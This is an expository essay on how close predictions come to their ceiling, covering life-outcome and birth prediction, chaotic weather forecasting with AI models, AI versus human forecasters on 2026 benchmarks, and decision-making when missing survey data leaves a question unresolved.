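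## Measuring how close predictions come to their ceiling

Calderon and colleagues knew that language models had not reached their ceiling because the researchers had separately tested what the models had stored. Most predictions come without such a test. If a model predicts children's school grades badly, the records may contain little about future grades, or the model may use the records poorly, and we can't tell which from the score. The best score so far shows only that the ceiling is at least that high.

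### Splitting an error into two parts

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, give a formula for the two parts of a prediction error. They call people observationally identical if every recorded variable has the same value for all of them. If Y is the outcome, X is a person's record and f(X) is the prediction, then

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y|X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y|X])²]

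The first term on the right is irreducible error, which measures how much outcomes vary among people with identical records. The second is learning error, which measures how far the prediction is from the average outcome of those people.

Suppose two pupils have identical records, and one later averages a grade of 2.0 and the other 4.0. The best prediction for both is 3.0, which gives an average squared error of 1. A model that predicts 3.5 has an average squared error of 1.25, so its learning error is 0.25. No method could remove the remaining error of 1 without information that distinguishes the two pupils.

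Irreducible error belongs to the information gap, and so does part of learning error, because a shortage of training cases is also missing information. A model trained on only a few similar pupils can't determine their true average, however good its inference. Learning error is therefore not quite the same as the computation gap.

The formula is hard to apply directly because detailed records are almost never identical. Lundberg and colleagues studied data with 12,942 variables per child. Even if each variable had only two possible values, there would be 2¹²⁹⁴² possible records, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Researchers therefore rely mostly on indirect tests, each of which can give misleading results.

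| What researchers vary or examine | Sign that information is missing | Why the sign can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| the method, on the same data | very different methods score about the same | they may share a weakness |
| the number of training cases | the score stops rising | a better method might learn more from them |
| the variables in each record | new variables raise the score | they may only make existing information easier to use |
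| the worst misses | the causes are absent from the records | an explanation found afterwards may be wrong |

### Predicting how children's lives turn out

The Fragile Families Challenge applied the first of these tests on a large scale in 2017 (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*). It used data on 4,242 of the 4,898 families in a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Participants received data from the child's birth to age 9 and had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades and perseverance, material hardship, eviction, and the main carer's job loss and participation in job training. They saw the outcomes for half of the 4,242 families, and the organisers kept the rest for testing.

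The organisers scored each entry with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average for every family. The best of 160 teams reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model did almost as well with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the birth, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, at age 9.

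The teams used many different techniques, but their predictions were similar. Even the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth, and combining entries helped little. The teams also made wrong predictions for the same families. These results suggest that a cleverer technique of the same general kind would not have helped much. But the shared errors are weaker evidence than they look, because most involved unusual outcomes, such as very low grades or an eviction, which any method that predicts close to the average will miss.

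To find out what the records lacked, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families, favouring those whose children's grades were much higher or lower than the best model had predicted. The person leading each interview did not know the child's grades. Some children's lives had changed after age 9, when the data ended. One girl's father died, her mother became depressed, and she began to struggle at school. A boy predicted to average 3.15 got 1.75 in a term when he attended online school from the basement and often played video games. His grades recovered after his mother stopped this.

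In other cases the relevant facts existed by age 9, but the survey had missed them. One girl averaged 3.75 instead of the predicted 3.04, perhaps because a neighbour got her ready for school each morning and her grandparents took her in. Another girl averaged 1.25 instead of the predicted 2.71. She had said in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available, but in her interview she described physical fights and said that her mother sometimes threw her out of the house.

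These stories can't prove what caused the grades, since other children lose a parent and do well. But they make it plausible that much of the error was irreducible. The interviews did not identify a small set of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. Adding many questions would reduce irreducible error but could increase learning error, because the model would have more to learn from the same number of families.

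The six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 484 outcomes from the same study, using up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. The most predictable outcomes included the child's height and whether the parents were married to each other, with R² values of about 0.6.

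For the median outcome, the full procedure raised R² by only 0.01 over a model with a single variable. Height was an exception, with R² rising from 0.33 to 0.62. But the single variable for height was the child's sex, and adding one unsurprising predictor, the child's height percentile at age 9, was enough to match the full procedure.

Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods on 2,121 families, half of the sample. They did not test newer systems that developers first train on many other prediction tasks, and they say it is an open question how well such systems would perform on these data. Those systems bring outside knowledge, so a better score from one could reflect more information as well as better inference.

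### Predicting who will have a child

*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring a ceiling. In a contest, 147 researchers used data up to 2020 to predict which residents of the Netherlands aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. One dataset came from government registers and covered everyone in that age range, about 6 million people. The other was a survey with known outcomes for only 1,382 people, but it asked about things like health, values and whether they intended to have children.

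The organisers scored entries by F1, which combines the percentage of new parents the model identified with the percentage of people it identified who had a child. A perfect score is 1. The best survey model identified 66% of the new parents, and 91% of the people it identified had a child, for an F1 of 0.76. The best register model scored 0.59. Births were more common among the survey respondents, which makes a high F1 easier to achieve. But when Sivak and colleagues tested both models on the same people, the register model still made larger errors.

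More data of the same kind would probably not have closed the gap. The register model had 4 million training cases but improved little beyond about 100,000. More advanced methods didn't help either. A fine-tuned language model and a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) that processed each life as a sequence of events both scored 0.57, slightly below a conventional method based on decision trees.

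New variables did improve predictions. A model that used only whether and when people intended to have a child scored 0.64. When the researchers removed the questions about intentions from two of the better survey models, their scores fell substantially, so the other answers could not replace the answers about intentions. Adding the register model's predictions to the survey model raised its score from 0.63 to 0.68 on people for whom both were available.

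Sivak and colleagues then estimated how well anyone could predict births if chance in reproduction were the only obstacle. They simulated a population in which only age, partnership and intentions mattered, and nobody's intentions changed. Couples who wanted a child tried every month, and chance determined when they conceived and whether the pregnancy led to a birth. Chance also determined which other couples had a child because their contraception failed. A model given everyone's age, partnership and intentions scored 0.94 on the simulated survey if failed contraception caused 1% of births, and 0.86 if it caused 17%.

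So the ceiling for the survey data probably lies between the 0.76 already achieved and 0.94. It is likely well below 0.94, because real people change their minds and meet or leave partners. The remaining shortfall could come from missing facts, weak inference or other kinds of chance, and we can't tell from the simulation how much each contributes. The 0.76 is also uncertain, because the test group had only 395 people. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.68 to 0.83.

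The simulated limit could also change. Sivak and colleagues treated differences in fertility between people of the same age as random, but genetic or health data might predict some of them. The exact month in which a couple conceives will probably remain unpredictable, because it depends on events in individual cells that nobody is likely to observe.

### Weather and chaos

Scientists understand the physics of weather much better than the course of people's lives. But weather is chaotic, which means that small errors in the starting data grow exponentially. If the initial error is e₀ and errors double every d days, the error after t days is

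e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/d)

A forecast stays useful until its error reaches some limit L, which happens after

T = d × log₂(L/e₀)

Suppose a temperature forecast starts with an error of 0.25 °C, the error doubles every two days, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches 4 °C. That takes four doublings, or 8 days. Measuring the starting temperature ten times more accurately adds log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 doublings, or 6.6 days. Measuring it a hundred times more accurately adds 13.3 days. Each extra week therefore requires roughly another tenfold improvement in measurement accuracy.

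How much a forecast gains from a smaller initial error depends heavily on how quickly errors double. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) estimates a doubling time of about 1.5 to 2.3 days in several AI weather models, so cutting the initial error tenfold would extend the forecast by about 5 to 7.6 days.

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use this logarithmic return to argue that some predictions have a ceiling that no amount of intelligence can raise. Every instrument has limited precision, and quantum physics makes perfect measurement impossible. Chaos can eventually magnify even atomic-scale uncertainty enough to affect large-scale events. They accept that a superintelligence might still predict the statistics of a chaotic system, such as how often storms occur, and find patterns that people have missed.

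The argument shows that a ceiling exists but not how far current forecasts are below it. Forecasters infer the starting state from scattered measurements, so better inference can reduce e₀ without new instruments. Their models of the atmosphere are also imperfect. A limit on prediction doesn't limit every decision equally, since people can repair a roof without being able to forecast next month's rain.

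Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, investigated how much forecast error comes from the starting data. They used GraphCast, an AI weather model, to make forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020. For each one, they compared the forecast with the weather that followed, calculated how to change the starting data to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. The changes were about as large as the usual uncertainty in the starting data.

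After these adjustments, the error at ten days was 86% lower on average, and all 732 forecasts improved by at least 77%. In 61 cases, Vonich and Hakim fitted the starting state to 32 days of later weather. Those forecasts were about as accurate at 15 days as ordinary ones at 5. By a common standard, they remained useful for 27.5 days, beyond the two weeks that meteorologists have traditionally considered the limit.

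Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because choosing the starting states required knowing the later weather. That knowledge was new evidence, and a general correction could not replace it. When Vonich and Hakim applied the average adjustment to every forecast, instead of tailoring it to each day, the error over 30 days fell by only 1–2%.

The result seems to show that the starting data, rather than the model, limits ordinary forecasts, but a changed starting state can also reduce error by compensating for the model's own mistakes. Vonich and Hakim checked this by giving the same adjusted starting states to another AI model, Pangu-Weather. Its error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. This improvement suggests that the original data contained real errors. The smaller improvement in Pangu-Weather suggests that many of the adjustments were compensating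 for GraphCast's mistakes, although Pangu-Weather also could not use all of the adjusted data.

Researchers also disagree about whether AI models can show how far ahead the real atmosphere can be predicted. In the full butterfly effect, the smallest errors grow fastest, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first tenfold improvement added 6.6 days and each further one added half as much as the last, the total gain could never exceed about 13 days. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that AI weather models lack this effect, and attributes this to training data that leave out small and fast processes.

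Researchers compared four versions of Pangu-Weather. The version that advanced the weather 24 hours at a time made useful forecasts for 9.3 days. In the version that advanced one hour at a time, small errors grew much faster, and forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Some of that difference may have come from errors accumulating over 24 times as many steps. But in a simple simulated system, models trained on every process also predicted the large-scale pattern about seven times worse than models that saw only coarse data. The models trained on every process failed to ignore details that didn't help, as an ideal reasoner would have done.

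GraphCast's forecasts may therefore stay accurate for a month partly because its simulated atmosphere is smoother than the real one. Vonich and Hakim suggest instead that small-scale errors may have little effect on large weather systems, since their forecasts matched real weather. Their experiment can't settle which explanation is right, because they chose each starting state to make the forecast match that same weather. It does show that different starting data can greatly improve GraphCast's forecasts, but not how much of that improvement would remain in a perfect model.

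### Signals that specialists did not know about

People can also be wrong about what a dataset contains. In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a neural network on photographs of the back of the eye. Given one photograph from a man and one from a woman, it could tell which was which about 97% of the time. Eye specialists knew of no visible difference that would make this possible.

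Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported a similar result in 2022 for X-rays and other scans. Their models could predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists can't read from these images. Differences in body size or disease did not explain the result. The models still worked on chest X-rays filtered so heavily that experts could no longer recognise them as X-rays.

In a 2024 follow-up, William Lotter found that the way hospitals took and processed chest X-rays influenced such predictions. Some of the information that readers don't notice in an X-ray may therefore be about the equipment or procedure rather than the patient's body, and it could disappear in another hospital.

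Written text can also contain unexpected information. *Large language models predict cognition and education* used essays by people born in Britain in 1958 to predict their cognitive ability and education. The accuracy of these predictions was close to or better than that of predictions from genetic data or expert assessment. The study did not establish which features of the essays made this possible.

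In weather forecasting, one estimated ceiling proved too low. Hassanzadeh and colleagues recall an old estimate that forecasting from past weather alone would require 10³⁰ years of records. It assumed that forecasters would look for a past day almost identical to today and copy what happened next. Modern AI models instead learn general rules, and can apply what happened in one region to another. With about 40 years of data, they now outperform the best physics-based models on many measures. The old estimate applied only to the matching method, and the records contained far more information than that method could extract.

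### Which predictions lack information

Predicting births is the best-supported case of missing information. Advanced methods and millions of extra training cases barely improved accuracy, while a few questions about people's intentions improved it a lot. Chance would still limit accuracy even for someone who knew everybody's plans.

Missing information also looks like the main limit on predicting children's lives, but this is less certain. Nobody has calculated an upper limit for those outcomes, and all the methods learned from the same few thousand families. A system with broad knowledge of how families live might find patterns that the 160 teams missed, as neural networks did in eye photographs. But its data on a girl at age 9 would still not include her father's later death.

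Both weak inference and missing information have limited weather forecasts. AI models made better forecasts from existing records, so inference was part of the problem. The improvement in Pangu-Weather suggests that errors in the starting data are another part. Researchers still disagree about how far ahead anyone could forecast with perfect data.

The evidence doesn't show whether predictions from medical images are generally close to their ceiling. A radiologist's failure to see something is poor evidence that the image doesn't contain it, and a model's failure is only somewhat better evidence. A stronger case that the signal is absent would need an independent reason, such as that the disease had not yet changed the tissue when the hospital took the scan.

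## Forecasting world events

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They argued that chance plays a large part in such events, so the irreducible error is high, and that people are already close to that limit.

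If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, trained forecasters have almost no computation gap, so a better reasoner could improve on them only slightly. Narayanan and Kapoor contrasted forecasting with chess, where machines win because they calculate faster. They thought speed mattered little in most other areas. They also said it was unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration (giving probabilities that don't match how often events happen).

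### How to score a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. For a forecast of 80%:

- if the event happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- if it does not happen, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Someone who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25. Perfect foresight would score 0, but even an ideal reasoner can't expect that when the evidence leaves real doubt. If the evidence supports a probability of 70%, the best forecast is 70%, and its expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, which can't be reduced without more evidence. Saying 90% instead is overconfident and raises the expected score by 0.04, to 0.25.

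Scores also depend on how hard the questions are, so a score of 0.12 on one set may be less impressive than 0.20 on another. In the fairest comparisons, all forecasters answer the same questions at the same time.

### Bias, noise and information

In 2021, Ville Satopää, Marat Salikhov, Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers proposed a way to divide forecasting skill into parts, called the BIN model (bias, information, noise). It treats each event as the result of many signals that add up to a total, Z\*, and the event happens if Z\* is above zero. The forecaster's own reading of the signals is Z. Then

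bias = E[Z] − E[Z\*]

information = Cov(Z, Z\*)

noise = Var(Z) − Cov(Z, Z\*)

A biased forecaster leans too far towards "yes" or "no" on average. Information is the part of the variation in their forecasts that follows the real signals, and noise is the part that doesn't.

Satopää and colleagues applied the model to four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. The organisers trained some forecasters, put some into teams, and identified the most accurate as superforecasters. Lower noise contributed consistently to the gains in accuracy from all three methods. So superforecasters do better partly because their judgment is steadier, not only because they know more.

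In the BIN model, a forecaster can reduce bias and noise without any new evidence. The model's information term is harder to interpret, because a forecaster who ignores an important article gets the same low value as one who never saw it. The model alone therefore can't separate a computation gap from an information gap.

### The results of 2026

The ForecastBench benchmark compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions, such as whether an inflation measure will rise, come from statistical series. The other half come from forecasting platforms, including prediction markets. In these markets, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and a contract's price serves as the crowd's estimate of the event's probability.

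In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the startup Cassi AI, showed no significant difference in accuracy from the superforecasters (p = 0.41). Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The institute said the results fitted parity better than an AI lead.

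The comparison has a serious weakness, because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and answered different questions from the newer AI systems. The institute adjusts for difficulty, but it acknowledged that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that steadily improving AI was being compared with a fixed human score.

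The market questions also come with a market price, which forecasters see before they answer. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market price on the day forecasts were due. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price, and none was significantly more accurate after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each was significantly more accurate than the price without that correction.

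This standard is demanding because the price forecasters see is ten days older than the one Dominus used. Those ten days of news and trading improved the market's Brier score from 0.084 to 0.077. Yet about three-quarters of the entries on the leaderboard scored no better than they would have by copying the older price.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, ran a fairer contest between people and AI. In early 2026, a team of its ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems answered the same 99 questions before anyone knew the outcomes. To score each yes-or-no question, Metaculus divided the probability the AI team gave to the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, then multiplied the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100.

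Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the AI team's average score in 2026 as −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The AI team gave the actual outcomes about 1% less probability than the professionals did, a gap too small to rule out luck. Individually, however, nine of the ten professionals beat every AI system. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team's score was −20.03, which corresponds to about 18% less probability than the professionals gave.

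AI did better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to anyone. In the spring, people took the top two places and an AI system from the startup Preseen came third. In July, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that forecasters on Metaculus gave a 15% chance that an AI would win the summer contest. On 5 September, AI systems came first, second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times. The newspaper noted that the human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world. A Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck also affects the ranking.

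A later test was less favourable to AI. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) tested language models on 144 market questions that opened in mid-September. The four main models had Brier scores between 0.217 and 0.244, and a newer one, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 0.208. The market did better, at 0.176. These were general models with a simple forecasting procedure, not the specialised systems that won the Cup, and a market combines the knowledge of many traders. The result is therefore consistent with AI matching individual people, but it shows that these models forecast less accurately than the traders' combined knowledge allowed.

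### Better reasoning or more reading

An AI forecaster can improve because it reasons better, reads more, has private data or averages many attempts. Most contest results mix these causes. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) separated several of them in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, using 1,417 questions from October 2025. They saved about 10,000 web pages for each question when it was asked, so an AI system could research it later without seeing the outcome. In some experiments, they gave models ready-made research summaries instead. The table shows how each change affected the Brier score.

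| Change | Before | After | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| newer version of Gemini Pro, same summaries and instructions | 0.138 | 0.129 | 0.009 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 does its own research instead of using summaries | 0.153 | 0.131 | 0.022 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro does its own research instead of using summaries | 0.141 | 0.143 | −0.002 |
| average of four agents instead of the best agent | 0.130 | 0.125 | 0.005 |
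| full forecasting system instead of the best agent | 0.130 | 0.119 | 0.011 |

The first row is the best evidence here for better inference, because both versions of Gemini read the same summaries, although the newer one may also have stored more background knowledge. The next two rows show that research skill differs between models. Opus did better than Gemini when each did its own research but worse when both read the summaries, so its lead came from finding better evidence rather than from judging evidence better.

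Metaculus also ran eight models at both standard and higher reasoning effort, with the same forecasting instructions. The higher setting scored better in all eight pairs. If the pairs were independent, this would happen by chance once in 256 times, but they weren't fully independent because all the models answered the same questions. Still, the result differs from the flat curves that Zhao and colleagues found when models without search answered factual questions. Forecasters have to weigh many pieces of evidence against each other, so extra reasoning can help them more.

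Models can also search more when they use more effort, which makes it hard to tell whether the extra reasoning or the extra information helped. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 at three effort levels on 90 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. An ordinary search agent did much worse at low effort. A system that had to break each question into an explicit model was more stable across effort levels. At medium and high effort, it was also more accurate than the ordinary agent and used far fewer searches. Organising the search better may therefore reduce some of the apparent need for more evidence.

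### What search adds

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an experiment that varied search and market prices separately. The table gives the Brier scores on ForecastBench market questions.

| | No search | Search |
|---|---|---|
| No market price | 0.116 | 0.085 |
| Market price | 0.103 | 0.075 |

Search alone improved the score by 0.031, the price alone by 0.013, and the two together by 0.041. This is slightly less than the sum of their separate effects, so they are weak substitutes. The price already reflects some of the news that a search would find. Copying the price would have scored 0.096, so the model with the price but no search made a good forecast worse by adjusting it.

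How the model searched also mattered. In an earlier part of the same work, running three fixed queries on one search service hardly helped, but letting the model choose follow-up queries helped. Reasoning and search complement each other here because a model has to work out what information it is missing before it can search for it.

Because these were past questions, search results could include later information. Tao and colleagues measured this risk by repeating their searches after the outcomes were known. With one service, results that passed the date filter practically revealed the answer for 92% of questions. To avoid this, they gave the models search results saved while the questions were still open.

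Without search results, none of the models did better than always forecasting 50%. Switching the search service changed one model's score by up to 0.043, while the four main models differed by only 0.027 when given the same evidence. Most of the difference between services came from one that performed badly, and Metaculus found no clear winner among the services it compared, so the choice of service may matter less in general than this result suggests.

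Tao and colleagues also examined cases where models did much worse than the market. An AI judge that knew the outcomes attributed nearly three times as much of the shortfall to public information the models had missed as to information they had misread. In one case, the market gave near-certain odds that an album would sell more than 50,000 in its first week, and it sold 61,000, but every search service had returned sales projections of at most 46,000.

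Some errors were also clearly failures of inference. One question was whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week. All four models had information that the canal's limits allowed at most 226, so this would happen only if the canal ran at full capacity. Three models still gave probabilities between 43% and 60%, while the market gave 6%. A judge shown the outcome may find such explanations too easily, so the ratio of nearly three to one is only a rough estimate.

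Liptay and colleagues asked expert human forecasters to review 130 of Opus's worst forecasts, and the experts found significant errors of strategic reasoning in only 24. Most of the others looked reasonable given what Opus had found. In one of the 24, Opus gave a 72% chance that Nigerian university staff would go on strike, largely because the union's president had threatened it. Opus overlooked his remark at the same press conference that the union had not yet decided when to start. A better system gave 30%, and no such strike took place.

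### Averaging, calibration and private data

Averaging forecasts helps even when none of them uses new evidence. Suppose two runs of a model give 60% and 80% to an event that happens. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.16 and 0.04, an average of 0.10. The averaged forecast of 70% scores 0.09. In the BIN model's terms, averaging cancels some of the noise.

The benefit of averaging forecasts runs out quickly. In the Metaculus contest, the best AI system alone scored about −4.5 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten systems scored about −2. Larger teams did worse as they included weaker systems. When systems use different sources, averaging also combines their information, so not all of the benefit comes from reducing noise.

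Developers can also correct forecasts that are systematically too cautious or too confident. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of eleven Metaculus analyses, reports that one such correction improved Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. The review also estimates that a good forecasting procedure built around a model improved forecasts about as much as nine months of model progress. That procedure can include research, averaging and correction, so the estimate doesn't show how much each contributes.

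The effect of private data is the least clear. The Hindustan Times reports that the startup Mantic gives its system paywalled datasets, but none of these experiments removed such data to measure its effect. Expensive data can't be essential to winning, because the winner of the summer Cup spent only a couple of thousand dollars on computing and data combined.

Much of AI's advantage may come from reading public sources that people don't have time for. A human forecaster who works with Preseen wrote in Telling the Future (2026) that AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board. A forecaster can use a public document only after reading it, so faster reading can raise the limit that missing information places on accuracy. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view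 that speed matters little outside tasks such as chess.

### Questions that remain untested

Nearly all of this evidence concerns events a few weeks or months away. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the resolved questions on ForecastBench lean towards the shortest horizons, and the Metaculus Cup covers about four months. For longer forecasts, sometimes the only check is whether forecasters agree. When Astral Codex Ten asked about the chance that respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040, two AI systems gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. These forecasts may agree because they are all right or because they share mistaken assumptions.

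Decision makers often need conditional forecasts, such as how likely a recession is if a particular party wins an election. In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten reported that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI on such questions about a year earlier and found that it did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The institute's researchers thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters.

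Causal forecasts are harder to check. A bad economy might help one party win and also continue after the election. A recession would then be more likely after that party won, even if its policies did no harm. Nobody can rerun the election to see what would have happened with a different winner, so the researchers are using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position and change one thing.

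According to Astral Codex Ten, leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, that year. Some experts see nothing unusual in this record, because advances in AI are correlated, so the misses may amount to one large error. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from historical frequencies works badly for AI.

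### Parity and the ceiling

The 2026 results don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people. The best evidence shows AI roughly level with them. None of the main contests shows AI far ahead of a professional team, and few of the questions were about geopolitics. Human forecasters also use AI for research now, so the team with automated tools that Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind is harder to beat than it was.

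Their explanation looks weaker than their prediction. If people were close to the limit because events are mostly chance, reading more and combining forecasts better should add little. Yet on ForecastBench, an AI system with search and the market price scored 0.075, compared with 0.096 for the price alone (lower is better). If this result holds up on live questions, a forecaster with more evidence could improve on the market, so the market was not at the limit.

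The gains may still be small in absolute terms. The scores that Liptay and colleagues report imply that always forecasting the overall frequency of "yes" would have scored about 0.198 on their questions. Their best system scored 0.119, and perfect calibration would have lowered this by only 0.002. As with the predictions of children's lives, the score alone doesn't show how much of the remaining 0.117 is due to chance.

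The answer probably depends on the subject. Sports leagues try to match teams evenly, which makes results hard to predict, and Tao and colleagues' models came within 0.004 of the market on standard sports questions. Almost all of the models' shortfall came from other questions, such as those about album sales and awards, where traders often had better information.

Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026) roughly estimates how much better AI could get at forecasting. On a scale where professional forecasters score about 35 and perfect foresight about 100, it suggests limits of 56, 65 or 85, depending on the past improvement used as a guide. Even at these limits, AI would improve a single forecast only modestly. If a market gave 50% to an event that was going to happen, the AI would give it between 54% and 62% on average. The limits come from rough analogies, one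 of them with chess, and don't measure how predictable world events are.

Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI would pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. If AI then kept improving, this would show that people had been well short of the best achievable accuracy. A plateau near the human level would be harder to interpret, since people and AI systems rely on much the same public sources and could all be missing the same facts.

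## When the data cannot settle the question

Some questions stay open however much data of the same kind is collected. Econometricians call this an identification problem. For example, if the people who ignore a survey differ from those who answer it, a survey ten times as large also has ten times as many missing answers, so the same doubt remains. By contrast, a forecaster who reads more news can usually expect to improve, even if each article adds less than the last.

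In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025, revised May 2026) doubt that AI on its present path will outperform people at such problems. Their argument starts from missing data.

### A survey with missing answers

Suppose a city asks its residents whether they would use a new bus route. Of all residents, 60% respond, and 70% of those say yes, so 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of all residents said yes. The true share who would say yes could be anywhere from 42%, if none of the remaining 40% would, to 82%, if all of them would.

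Let y be 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and let z be 1 for residents who respond and 0 for the rest. Then

E(y) = E(y|z=1) P(z=1) + E(y|z=0) P(z=0)

The survey supplies every term on the right except E(y|z=0), the share of non-respondents who would say yes. That share could be anything from 0 to 1, so the range for E(y) is always as wide as the share of people who did not respond. Asking a million residents instead of a thousand would estimate the 42% and the 82% more precisely but would not bring them closer together.

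More reasoning about the same answers would not narrow the range either. One analyst might put the true share at 45% and another at 80% without either making a mistake, because both figures are consistent with the answers. The doctor with the patient's file was better off because we stipulated how often each kind of file belonged to an ill patient, which fixed the ceiling. The survey provides no such probability for the people who didn't answer. Getting a single figure requires either a different kind of data or an assumption.

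Analysts usually assume that answers are missing at random, meaning that non-respondents would have answered as the respondents did. A weaker assumption only limits how far the two groups' answers can differ. The table shows what each assumption implies for the bus survey.

| Assumption about non-respondents | Share of all residents who would say yes |
|---|---|
| none | 42% to 82% |
| within 20 points of respondents | 62% to 78% |
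| within 10 points of respondents | 66% to 74% |
| the same as respondents | 70% |

Manski calls the trade-off in this table the law of decreasing credibility. Stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions, but those conclusions deserve less trust. He uses the term "incredible certitude" for reporting the sharp conclusion without good grounds for the assumption.

Election polls are an extreme case. In a May 2024 poll that Dominitz and Manski discuss, 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted responded. Without assumptions, his true support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. Pollsters can narrow this range by comparing earlier polls with election results, a different kind of data, but they then have to assume that non-respondents have not changed much since.

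The missing-at-random assumption can become less safe as researchers record more about each person, although statisticians often argue that it becomes safer. Suppose half of the city's residents are young and half are old, and 60% of each group respond. Among the young, 80% of respondents and 60% of non-respondents would say yes. Among the old, 60% of respondents and 80% of non-respondents would. Overall, 70% of respondents and 70% of non-respondents would say yes, so the assumption gives the right answer for the city. But it fails within each age group, and an analyst who used it would put support among the young at 80% when it is 72%. This matters for AI because systems that learn from thousands of variables can make the assumption look better founded than it is.

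### Choosing well without knowing the answer

The city may not need to know what share of residents would use the route. Suppose that opening it is worth that share minus 0.5, and that not opening it is worth 0. The regret of a choice is how much less it turns out to be worth than the best choice would have been.

| | Payoff if the share is 42% | Payoff if the share is 82% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
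| open the route | −0.08 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| do not open it | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |

The minimax-regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage described in 1951, chooses the action whose largest regret is smallest. If w(c, s) is the payoff of action c when the facts are s, the rule solves

min over c of max over s of [max over d of w(d, s) − w(c, s)]

Here it recommends opening the route. Learning the missing answers could at best save the city from a regret of 0.08, so that is also the most they could be worth to it. A 40-point gap in the city's knowledge therefore does little harm. If the payoff from opening the route were the share minus 0.4, the gap would do no harm, because opening it would be right for every possible share. The gap does the most harm when the break-even share is 62%, the middle of the range, because either choice then risks a regret of 0.2.

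Other reasonable rules can give different answers. The maximin rule is to choose the option with the best worst-case payoff. Here that means not opening the route, since not opening it cannot lose anything. A Bayesian would put probabilities on the possible shares and choose the option with the better average payoff, but would have to take those probabilities from outside the survey. Decision theorists have not agreed on one best rule, and more computing power would not resolve the disagreement, since all three calculations are easy.

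### The treatment a patient did not get

Every comparison of treatments has missing data of this kind, because nobody can observe what would have happened to a patient under the treatment they did not receive. Suppose 60% of a hospital's patients got drug A and 70% of those recovered, while the other 40% got drug B and half of those recovered. The recovery rate could have been anywhere from 42% to 82% if everyone had taken A, the same range as in the survey, and anywhere from 20% to 80% if everyone had taken B.

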